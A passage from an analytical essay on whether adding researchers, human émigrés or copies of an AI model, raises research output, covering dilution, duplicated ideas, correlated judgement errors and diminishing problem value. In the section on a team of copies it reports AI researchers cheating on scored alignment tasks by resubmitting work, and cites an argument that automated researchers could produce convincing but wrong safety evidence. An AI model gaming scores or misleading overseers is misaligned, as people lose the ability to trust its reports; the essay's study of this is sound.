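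After 1992, mathematicians took longer to move out of Soviet-style fields. Their first paper outside those fields came 5.1 years after their previous paper, up from 2.3 years before 1992. For mathematicians moving in the opposite direction, the gap grew only from 2.2 to 3.4 years. So Americans lost papers partly because they were avoiding competition, not only because editors and departments turned them away.

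Another possibility is that Soviet knowledge itself slowed Americans down by adding to the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones described. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) tested Jones's prediction that a heavier burden leads to specialization and larger teams, using theoretical mathematics papers from 1970 to 2010 that had no Soviet authors. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards in the three most Soviet-style fields, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the three least Soviet-style fields.

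Authors in the Soviet-style fields also began to cite more Soviet work, and each author's range of topics narrowed by about 7 per cent relative to that of authors in the other fields. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), again reports that teams grew most where Soviet mathematics had been strongest.

Agrawal and colleagues did not measure output per person, so their results are consistent with a fall in it. If anything, those results suggest that the fall was larger than it appears, because Borjas and Doran gave every coauthor full credit for a paper, which inflates individual counts as teams grow.

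Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern of larger teams in Japanese journals, although Japan received hardly any émigrés. This suggests that the larger teams were not just a response to competition for jobs. Japanese mathematicians could also read the newly available Soviet work, so if the burden of knowledge reduced output, those in Soviet-style fields should have published less. They did not clearly do so. New knowledge therefore seems to have changed how mathematicians worked, but the shortage of posts probably explains more of the American losses.

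### German chemists in the 1930s

An earlier group of refugees had a very different effect. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. They compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields.

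Established inventors in those fields did not become more productive. The growth came mainly from people who were new to the émigrés' subjects. In mathematics, a smaller share of newcomers chose the ten Soviet-style fields after the émigrés arrived. Before 1992, 32 per cent of American mathematicians wrote their first paper in one of these fields, compared with 25 per cent afterwards. Existing researchers did not gain in either case, but the cases differ in whether new people joined them.

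Limits on how much output can be recorded probably explain part of that difference. A patent office can grant a patent for every invention that qualifies, but a journal has a limited number of pages. Chemists could also work for companies, which can hire more researchers when new discoveries are profitable, while most research mathematicians depended on a nearly fixed number of university posts.

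The émigré chemists' effect on the whole country may have been smaller than 31 per cent, because some inventors may have moved into the émigrés' subjects from other branches of chemistry. Borjas and Doran followed individuals across fields, so switching fields could not create an apparent gain or loss in the same way.

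## What changes when a researcher can be copied

The émigré mathematicians were more capable than most of the people they joined, but only 336 of them settled in the United States. A company with a capable AI model can run as many copies of it as its computers can support, and every copy has the same trained abilities.

New researchers lower a group's average ability only if they are less able than that average. If the whole group consists of copies of one model working under the same conditions, all of them are equally able, so the average stays the same whether the company adds one copy or a million. The millionth copy may still contribute less than the first if it repeats other copies' work, or if there isn't enough computing power or enough people to check the results.

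### Ten copies compared with ten times the staff

If an employer hires strictly from the top of a power-law pool with an α of 2, total output grows in proportion to N^(1 − 1/α), where N is the number of researchers. Expanding the staff tenfold therefore raises output about 3.2-fold, and the added researchers are on average 24 per cent as able as the original ones. Ten equally able researchers whose work does not overlap produce ten times as much as one, but the employer would need a hundred times its original staff to raise output tenfold by hiring. With an α of 3, tenfold hiring raises output 4.6-fold, and a tenfold rise in output takes 32 times the staff.

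Copying also lets an employer choose whom to copy. With an α of 2 and a pool of a million people, the best 10,000 have an average ability of 20 and the best person has an ability of 1,000, so 200 copies of that person would match all 10,000. Real distributions probably have thinner tails than this. If ability is lognormal with a σ of 1, matching the best 10,000 takes about 1,300 copies of the best person.

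When an AI company trains a better model, it can replace every copy at once. No university can do that with its staff.

### How forecasts treat researcher quality

Some forecasters assume that all researchers are equally productive. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine whether AI systems that could do all AI research would make progress faster and faster without more hardware. In their simplest model, every AI researcher writes one paper a month. Papers make the software more efficient, so the same computers can run more researchers. The model starts with one researcher, and the first two papers double efficiency, which takes two months. There are then two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, so progress is slowing down. If it takes three papers, they need a month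 and a half, so progress is speeding up.

Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to many millions within a few years. Eth and Davidson treat such a workforce as equivalent to "millions of top-notch human researchers", provided that each copy can match a top researcher. They think most people who do AI research today are far from the limits of human ability, so they forecast a workforce that is more able as well as larger. They also describe a less favourable case, in which an early system needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then equal only a few thousand experts.

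Davidson has since tried to measure improvements in researchers' ability and increases in their number on one scale. In the later model, making every researcher somewhat more capable counts as tripling their number if it speeds up progress by the same amount. Under Davidson's central assumptions, a tenfold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) makes researchers progress four times as fast.

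Davidson checked this estimate against a survey of AI researchers used for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The answers suggested that a laboratory staffed entirely by top researchers would be 2.5 times as productive as a real one, and 6.25 times as productive as one staffed entirely by median researchers. The 6.25 figure is more relevant to copies, because upgrading a model improves all of them together. Combined with an estimate of how much compute it takes to produce a better researcher, the survey implied a speed-up of about 2.2 instead of four. Davidson considers the conversion between quality and quantity a major uncertainty, and accepts that one genius might be worth more than any number of average researchers.

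The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, models quality separately as "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) fitted their model to recent evidence of faster progress. In the median case, AI systems already matched a median human researcher's taste in September 2026. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, a company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. It might prefer the AI researchers because they were faster or more numerous, even if each one was weaker than the best people.

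### Why human headcounts may mislead

These forecasts depend on how quickly research gets harder. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software capacity doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. The research organization Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) for image-recognition software, using the number of researchers to measure research effort.

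A fall in researchers' average ability would make that estimate too low for copies. If the number of researchers grew by 20 per cent a year and software capacity by 28 per cent, r would be 28/20, or 1.4. But if average ability fell by 5 per cent a year, total ability would have grown by only about 15 per cent, and the return to ability would be 28/15, or about 1.9. In the power-law model with a fixed pool of candidates, r is corrected by dividing it by 1 − 1/α. An α of 2 would double r, so an estimate of 0.7, which implies a slowdown, would become 1.4, which implies acceleration.

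But average ability may have risen. AI research became much better paid and more prestigious, which could have drawn able people from physics, mathematics and other fields. If average ability rose by 5 per cent a year in the same example, the corrected r would be about 1.1. Forethought cautions that researcher quality may have changed but does not estimate by how much. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for the American economy cannot provide that estimate, because it covers all researchers and relies mostly on the expansion of college education.

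Historical data also cannot easily distinguish dilution from duplication. If a field's headcount rose tenfold and its output 3.2-fold, that would fit less able entrants (an α of 2) whose work did not overlap with anyone else's, and ten copies of a researcher would then produce ten times as much as one. It would equally fit researchers of constant ability whose work overlapped (a λ of 0.5), and ten copies would then produce only 3.2 times as much.

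Growth in computing power also causes an error, in the opposite direction from dilution. AI researchers had more computing power for experiments as their numbers grew, and an estimate based on headcount counts the resulting progress as the researchers' own. Copies sharing a fixed amount of hardware would not get that help, so their returns could be lower than r suggests, even if human researchers had become less able.

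### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on what AI adds to research inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate that included other companies' models was 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

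Doubling overall progress probably requires far more than doubling research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure. Because progress also comes from more training compute, Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each, labour must have increased four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold.

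The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that progress scales with the square root of labour. If progress scaled with labour to the power 0.7 instead, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would require only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour, before allowing for used-up ideas. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a 12-fold increase in their productivity, which is close to Cotra's figure, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

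Cotra compares a tenfold increase to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and warns against picturing it as ten people in place of each researcher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold speed-up as AI being as useful as having employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

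The difference is large when researchers' work overlaps. This table gives original calculations of how much output rises after three kinds of tenfold increase. The hiring row uses an α of 2, and the last row assumes that experiments speed up along with the researchers.

| Change | No overlap (λ = 1) | Considerable overlap (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the staff, hired from the top downward | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
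| Ten copies of every existing researcher | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| The same staff working ten times as fast | 10 times | 10 times |

If researchers' work overlaps considerably, an employer would need 10,000 times its original staff to match a tenfold speed-up by hiring. This supports Cotra's view that Anthropic probably could not have accelerated its research this much by hiring any number of people. It also means that we cannot infer from a tenfold increase in useful labour how many copies Anthropic runs or how able each one is.

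Extra AI labour does not seem to have reached a firm limit so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Strong at some tasks and weak at others

A model can be excellent at one part of research and poor at another, but the copying argument depends on treating ability as a single number. Suppose a project takes 90 days of programming and experiments and ten days of deciding what to study and what the results mean. If copies cut the 90 days to nine but a person still needs ten days for the rest, the project takes 19 days and finishes 5.3 times as fast. If ten times as many copies cut the nine days to 0.9, the project still takes 10.9 days. Each new copy is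 as able as the last but adds almost nothing, because the person's work still takes ten days.

As a human workforce grows, it may eventually include someone who is good at a task the others do badly, as happened when Los Alamos brought in experts on shock waves. Copies of one model all do the same tasks badly, so their operator has to give those tasks to people or a different model.

Recent tests show this kind of unevenness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the same tests the models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful,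 and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may have set a high standard for the evaluations, since designing them is METR's own work.

Epoch AI also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results to train models. Feedback on the choice of a research direction is much slower and less certain. A model may therefore keep getting better at running experiments for some time without improving as much at deciding which ones to run.

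Strength at other steps can make up for a weak one, so the weak step does not always limit the pace of research. In Shockley's account of research, output is the product of eight abilities. A model twice as good as a colleague at seven of them and a tenth as good at the eighth would produce 12.8 times as much. For example, a model that is poor at choosing between ten ideas may be able to test all ten, provided the tests use few resources and the results are easy to judge.

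### A research team made of copies

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested copies on a problem of this kind. Their AI researchers tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery of the user's opinions. Public benchmarks already measured each behaviour.

For each of the ten problems, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then shared the result with the other copies and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten problems, and they also worked on a benchmark the copies had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

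Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The human ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the copies beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the copies closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

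The comparison gave the copies an advantage. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a score. The copies' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison of ability. They conclude that AI researchers can search through methods on a scale people cannot match.

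This large search seems to have made human judgment less valuable. Chen and colleagues gave 30 groups of copies a human idea to start from and let another 30 groups choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. In work that a benchmark can score, trying many methods may substitute for good taste in choosing one.

Copies were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, though the $4 excludes the cost of the computers that trained the small models. In an earlier project, Anthropic ran nine copies for a combined 800 hours at $22 per copy-hour, including training costs, so almost seven copy-hours cost as much as one human hour. The copies' final score was 0.97, where 1 means fully matching a model trained on correct answers.

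Neither result shows that ten times as many copies would produce ten times as much. The main experiments by Chen and colleagues always used teams of five, so they do not measure the value of a sixth copy. They also cover only problems with a clear score. Even on those problems, 39 of 1,601 proposed methods involved cheating, usually resubmitting the same work in the hope of a luckier result.

Research without a reliable score could go much worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that AI researchers could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a dangerous AI system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. More copies would then produce more reports but no more knowledge. A copy whose errors misled the people relying on it could have a negative marginal product.

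### Cheaper models as marginal workers

A developer can add AI labour by running weaker models as well as copies of its best one. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and checked for cheating, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed the literature and tested the finished models' behaviour. Physicists and technicians at Los Alamos divided their work in a similar way.

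If developers use weaker models for additional work, average ability falls again. Suppose a strong model has an ability of 1 and uses ten units of computing power, while a weaker one has an ability of 0.5 and uses one unit. A developer with 1,000 units can run 100 strong copies and produce 100 results. If only half the work needs the strong model, the developer can run 50 strong copies and 500 weak ones, which triples output to 300 results but lowers average ability by 45 per cent.

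This differs from dilution through hiring because the developer has not run out of strong researchers. It can buy another strong copy at the same price and does so whenever the extra ability is worth the cost. The average ability of an AI workforce may therefore reflect the price of computing power more than a shortage of talent.

Weaker copies are less useful when only the best result counts. As with human recruits, a copy with half the ability has (1/2)^k times the chance of an exceptional result, where k is the tail exponent of the results. With a k of 2, the 500 weak copies are equivalent to 125 strong ones, well above the 50 they replaced. With a k of 4, they are equivalent to only 31, so the developer should have kept the strong copies.

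How much output a developer loses by using a weaker model depends on the task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the stronger Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

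A slightly weaker model can do useful research on a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct ten bad behaviours in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores a little higher on a general capability index. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65 per cent on a test of those behaviours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, and the test did not cover other kinds of bad behaviour.

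Even copies of one model can differ in ability if they get different amounts of compute. Forethought points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often do better when they can think for longer. Suppose a copy's output is proportional to its compute raised to the power 0.3. If a developer divides the same compute among ten times as many copies, each produces about half as much as before, and total output rises about fivefold instead of tenfold.

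## How much copies of one model repeat each other

Copies of one model are equally able, but ten of them may not achieve ten times as much as one. They learned from the same data, so they have the same information, favor the same approaches and tend to miss the same mistakes. Their work differs only because a language model picks each word partly at random and an operator can give each copy different instructions or reading.

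### Two models of repetition

Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas worth trying, and each copy picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. The chance that all n copies miss a particular idea is 0.999^n, so on average:

distinct ideas = 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^n)

A thousand copies find about 632 ideas, and 5,000 find about 993. Doubling the copies from 10 to 20 almost doubles the number of ideas, but doubling them from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only 37 per cent. This calculation suits work in which every new find is useful, such as proposing hypotheses or looking for bugs in a program.

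Other research tasks call for a judgement, such as estimating a quantity or deciding which of two proposals is better. Averaging several judgements helps because individual errors partly cancel out, but errors that all the copies share do not. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n judgements is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one. The average is therefore as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent judgements:

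independent judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of copies is worth at most ten independent judges.

| Copies | Distinct ideas out of 1,000 | Independent judgements if ρ = 0.1 | Independent judgements if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 95 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

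The figures in the second column are optimistic because they were calculated as if all ideas were equally likely to be picked. If half of all picks fell on the ten most popular ideas, 1,000 copies would find only about 403 different ideas.

### Repeated research ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) reported an early sign of heavy repetition in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They had a language model write 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics in language processing. Software scored how similar each idea was in meaning to every earlier one, with 1 as the maximum, and counted it as a duplicate if any score was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, and new ideas became rarer as the model generated more.

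Expert reviewers still rated a selection of the model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. A model can therefore produce original ideas but soon start repeating them.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similar repetition outside research. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so replacing some copies with another company's model might add little variety.

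These scores exaggerate the repetition, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity score even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Pairs with clearly different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains. Si and colleagues' count of distinct ideas also depends on a threshold of 0.8, so the true number could be above 200, although they used different software to measure similarity.

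When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses mentioned a river. People might often choose a river too. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

### Shared mistakes

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) is the closest test of copies' errors. Seven open models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, and each model judged every answer ten times. On the main set of questions, the correlation between one model's repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgements were therefore worth fewer than two independent ones, and adding more copies could not have raised the total above two. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, so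 the results are only a rough guide to how copies of a leading model would behave.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

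Two other studies used the same formula. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and instructions on product descriptions from online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges built from open models.

| Study | Judgements | Worth in independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 by the same model | 1.1–1.8 |
| Kohli | 9 by different models | 2.2 |
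| *SynthAVE* | 21 by models with various instructions | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 by different judges | 3.5 |

All four studies used tasks with a few fixed answers, and errors may be less correlated in open-ended work such as reviewing a paper. Errors may not become less correlated as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

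### Repeated attempts at checkable problems

Shared errors do less harm when someone can check the answers, because one correct answer is then enough. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving any given problem and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is 89 per cent. But if the model always solves the same fifth of problems and never solves the rest, ten copies do no better than one.

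Real problems seem to fall between these extremes. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tested an open model on 50 problems as hard as those at the International Mathematical Olympiad. With eight attempts per problem and a vote on the answer, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, and 42 in the best run. According to the competition's organizers, at least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45.5 problems, and at least one of 100 on about 49.

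Further attempts kept finding solutions, but with steeply falling returns. The attempts must also have tended to fail on the same problems, because if every attempt had even a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, 20 attempts would almost certainly have solved all 50.

The difference between voting and checking was larger in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers may have been guesses.

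More attempts also need more computing power. When Nitarach increased a smaller model's attempts from 8 to 32 within the same time limit, each attempt had less time and the score fell from 31 to 26.

### Teams of agents

Copies that work together can also repeat each other if the task is hard to divide. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer. As long as there were many separate tests to pass, each copy could work on a different one. But when they tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which was a single large task, every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 of them did not help.

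Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the files and giving each copy a different random selection of the rest. The copies then ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again. Their abilities had not changed, so the repetition came from how the task was organized.

Agents can duplicate each other's work even when they have a coordinator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that more than one agent worked on 41 per cent of subtasks in centrally coordinated teams and on 50 per cent in decentralized ones. The centrally coordinated teams used almost four times as much text as a single agent. Some of the repetition was useful, because a second agent can catch the first one's errors.

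Adding agents to a discussion can make the results worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams built on one model often improved at first and then got worse as they grew. On abstract algebra and formal logic, accuracy fell by about 27 per cent when a team based on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, grew from one agent to eight.

Evidence on research ideas is harder to interpret. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 topics and write 50 research proposals on each, whatever the group's size. Their measure of the number of distinct ideas rose slightly, from about 3.1 in groups of three to 3.3 in groups of seven. They divided this measure by the number of agents, so the ratio they reported fell from 1.03 to 0.47. The larger groups' proposals were only slightly more varied, but this does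 not show how much seven agents writing separate proposals would repeat each other.

### Does variety improve research?

Repetition matters less if one good approach is enough. But *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a finding by Audran-Reiss and coauthors that agents with more varied ideas did better on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. In *FML-bench* (2025), agents using the same model also tended to do better on five research tasks when they explored more widely.

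A later, larger study, *FML-bench* (2026), compared six agents on 18 tasks and found no significant association between the variety of their solutions and their final performance. Building on the best result so far worked well when improvements were easy to find, and a broader search worked better when they were rare. Copies that converge on one approach may therefore do well until that approach stops working.

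### Tests of remedies

The clearest test of assigning different directions comes from Anthropic's earlier project with nine copies. Anthropic gave each copy a deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for examining a model's inner workings or changing how much weight each piece of training data received. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, compared these copies with nine others that had no assigned starting points. The team without starting points soon concentrated on a few methods, such as training a model on its own answers. It improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

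The comparison involved only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. The starting points also came from people, so they may have provided useful advice as well as variety. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a long list of specific ideas beforehand, the list was again skewed towards a few methods, and the copies that worked from it did much worse.

Shared records can stop copies from repeating work they can see has been done. In the example with 1,000 ideas, a perfect record would let 1,000 copies try all of them instead of 632, an increase of 58 per cent. Carlini had each copy claim a task by adding a file to a shared folder, so that no other copy would start it. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues found that copies did best when each had all the others' findings in its own workspace and could browse them freely.

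But a record does not help copies think of different ideas. The team without assigned directions converged even though its members could read each other's findings on a shared forum. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that communication can also make judgements less independent. Copies judging something should therefore probably reach their own answers before comparing them.

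Changing the instructions has had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, including telling the model to avoid the answer most models would give. The strongest versions reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. On the olympiad problems, Nitarach assigned different strategies to different attempts, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. This produced no reliable improvement, partly because the alternative strategies were less effective than the original instructions.

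Giving agents different roles helped more in open-ended work. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more varied roles widened the range of research ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that varied roles and extra product requirements both increased the variety of product ideas, while asking an agent to keep making its ideas bolder reduced it.

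**New information** may work better than new instructions because it gives copies different material to work from. *Nova* (2024) had a model plan literature searches to find papers that would make its next ideas more novel and varied. The model produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as it did without this planning.

**Using different models** reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, a very large panel would then be worth at most 2.9 independent judgements instead of 1.9. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers.

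**Further training** is the least tested remedy. Chen, Tong and colleagues report that models with stronger alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer wants, produced less varied proposals without a matching gain in quality. Changing that training might restore some variety. Jiang and colleagues suggest doing so but, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, did not test whether it works.

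### Human researchers also repeat each other

Human researchers duplicate work too, which may be one reason published estimates of λ are below 1. Reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues noticed that the human ideas often focused on problems and datasets already common in the field. Each of the 49 human experts wrote only one idea, so the study cannot show how much 4,000 people would have repeated each other.

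The available comparisons still suggest that people's ideas are more varied than models'. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' research ideas covered a substantially narrower range than people's. In the study of product ideas, people working without AI produced the most varied set, and letting a person choose the problem for an AI to solve also worked well.

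People's errors seem less correlated too. Kohli estimated that a sample of ten human judgements of the sentence pairs was worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. By the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison favours people, because the study defined the correct answer as the majority view of the same group of 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made would not have counted as an error.

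Copies may still be the better choice for finding ideas because they are cheap. At the hourly costs Anthropic reported, an employer could run 37 copies for the price of one researcher. If each copy picked one of only 200 equally likely ideas, the 37 would find about 34 different ones. The advantage nearly disappears for judgements. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 37 would be worth just under two independent judges, while three equally accurate people with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth 2.5.

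## Whether the next research problem is worth less

Even AI copies that never repeated each other's work could face diminishing returns, because a field has a limited number of good problems. If a laboratory starts with its most promising problems, each researcher it adds, human or AI, has to work on something less valuable, however able that researcher is.

### A queue of problems

The sensible order for solving problems depends on their value per unit of effort. Suppose one problem is worth 100 and takes ten years to solve, another is worth 30 and takes two years, and a third is worth 8 and takes one year. They yield 10, 15 and 8 a year, so a researcher should begin with the problem worth 30. Someone who works twice as fast should solve them in the same order, but would reach the worst one sooner. Doubling everyone's ability therefore uses up the good problems just as quickly as doubling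 the staff.

If every problem takes the same effort and the problems' values follow a power law, the formula for hiring from the top of the ability distribution also applies to problems. Total value grows in proportion to N^(1 − 1/γ), where N is the number of problems people work on and γ (gamma) is the tail exponent of the problems' values. The worked figures in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.

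| γ | Value from ten times as many problems | Value from a hundred times as many problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| 5 | 6.3 times | 40 times |

For example, suppose a field has a million open problems, the least valuable is worth 1, and γ is 2. A hundred researchers who solve one problem each produce a total value of about 18,600, or 186 per head. Ten thousand researchers produce about 198,500, or 20 per head.

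In the idea production function, this queue gives a λ of 1 − 1/γ. A γ of 2 therefore gives a λ of 0.5, the same as heavy duplication would, even if no two researchers ever do the same work. Copying existing researchers instead of hiring new ones avoids diluting quality, but the added researchers still have to take less valuable problems.

All this assumes that researchers can tell which problems are best. If they chose at random, the ten-thousandth problem would be worth as much on average as the first, just as hiring at random causes no dilution. But the first hundred would be worth much less than if researchers had picked the best ones first.

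The average value of problems can fall without any waste. Suppose a funder pays for every problem that is worth more than it costs to solve. If the cost falls by nine tenths and γ is 2, a hundred times as many problems qualify. The funder spends ten times as much and gets ten times the value, so each dollar buys as much as before, even though the average problem is worth a tenth of what it was. If AI makes research very cheap, we should expect people to use it on many problems that were never worth a human researcher's time.

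### How the queue differs from fishing out

The queue depends on how many problems people work on at once, while fishing out depends on how many they have already solved. Suppose the field with a million problems gets a new list every year. Its hundred researchers produce 18,600 every year. If the workforce grows to 10,000 and later shrinks back to a hundred, output per head recovers completely.

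Now suppose no new problems arrive. The hundred researchers still produce 18,600 in the first year but only about 8,300 in the second, because they have already solved the hundred best problems. Output per head falls by more than half even though no new researchers have joined.

How much a very fast AI workforce can produce depends on whether overlapping work is the only obstacle or new problems are also limited. If overlap is the only obstacle, the same staff working ten times as fast produce ten times as much. But if a field gets its new problems at a fixed rate, for example from new diseases or new telescopes, the faster staff finish a year's work in about five weeks and then turn to worse problems. They avoid this only if their results raise new problems as quickly as old ones are solved.

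### Research grants below the usual cut-off

Funding agencies rank the projects they are offered, so a sudden increase in their budgets shows how quickly value falls further down the list. The American economic stimulus of 2009 gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, an extra $10.4 billion on top of its normal budget of $25–30 billion a year. NIH spent $1.73 billion of the new money on applications that reviewers had judged worthwhile but scored too low for the regular budget. The applicants had submitted their proposals before they knew about the stimulus, so they could not have written them to suit it.

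Two studies compared these projects with regular ones, with conflicting results. Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, studied R01s, NIH's standard research grants, from its heart, lung and blood institute. The papers per grant in this table are calculated from their totals.

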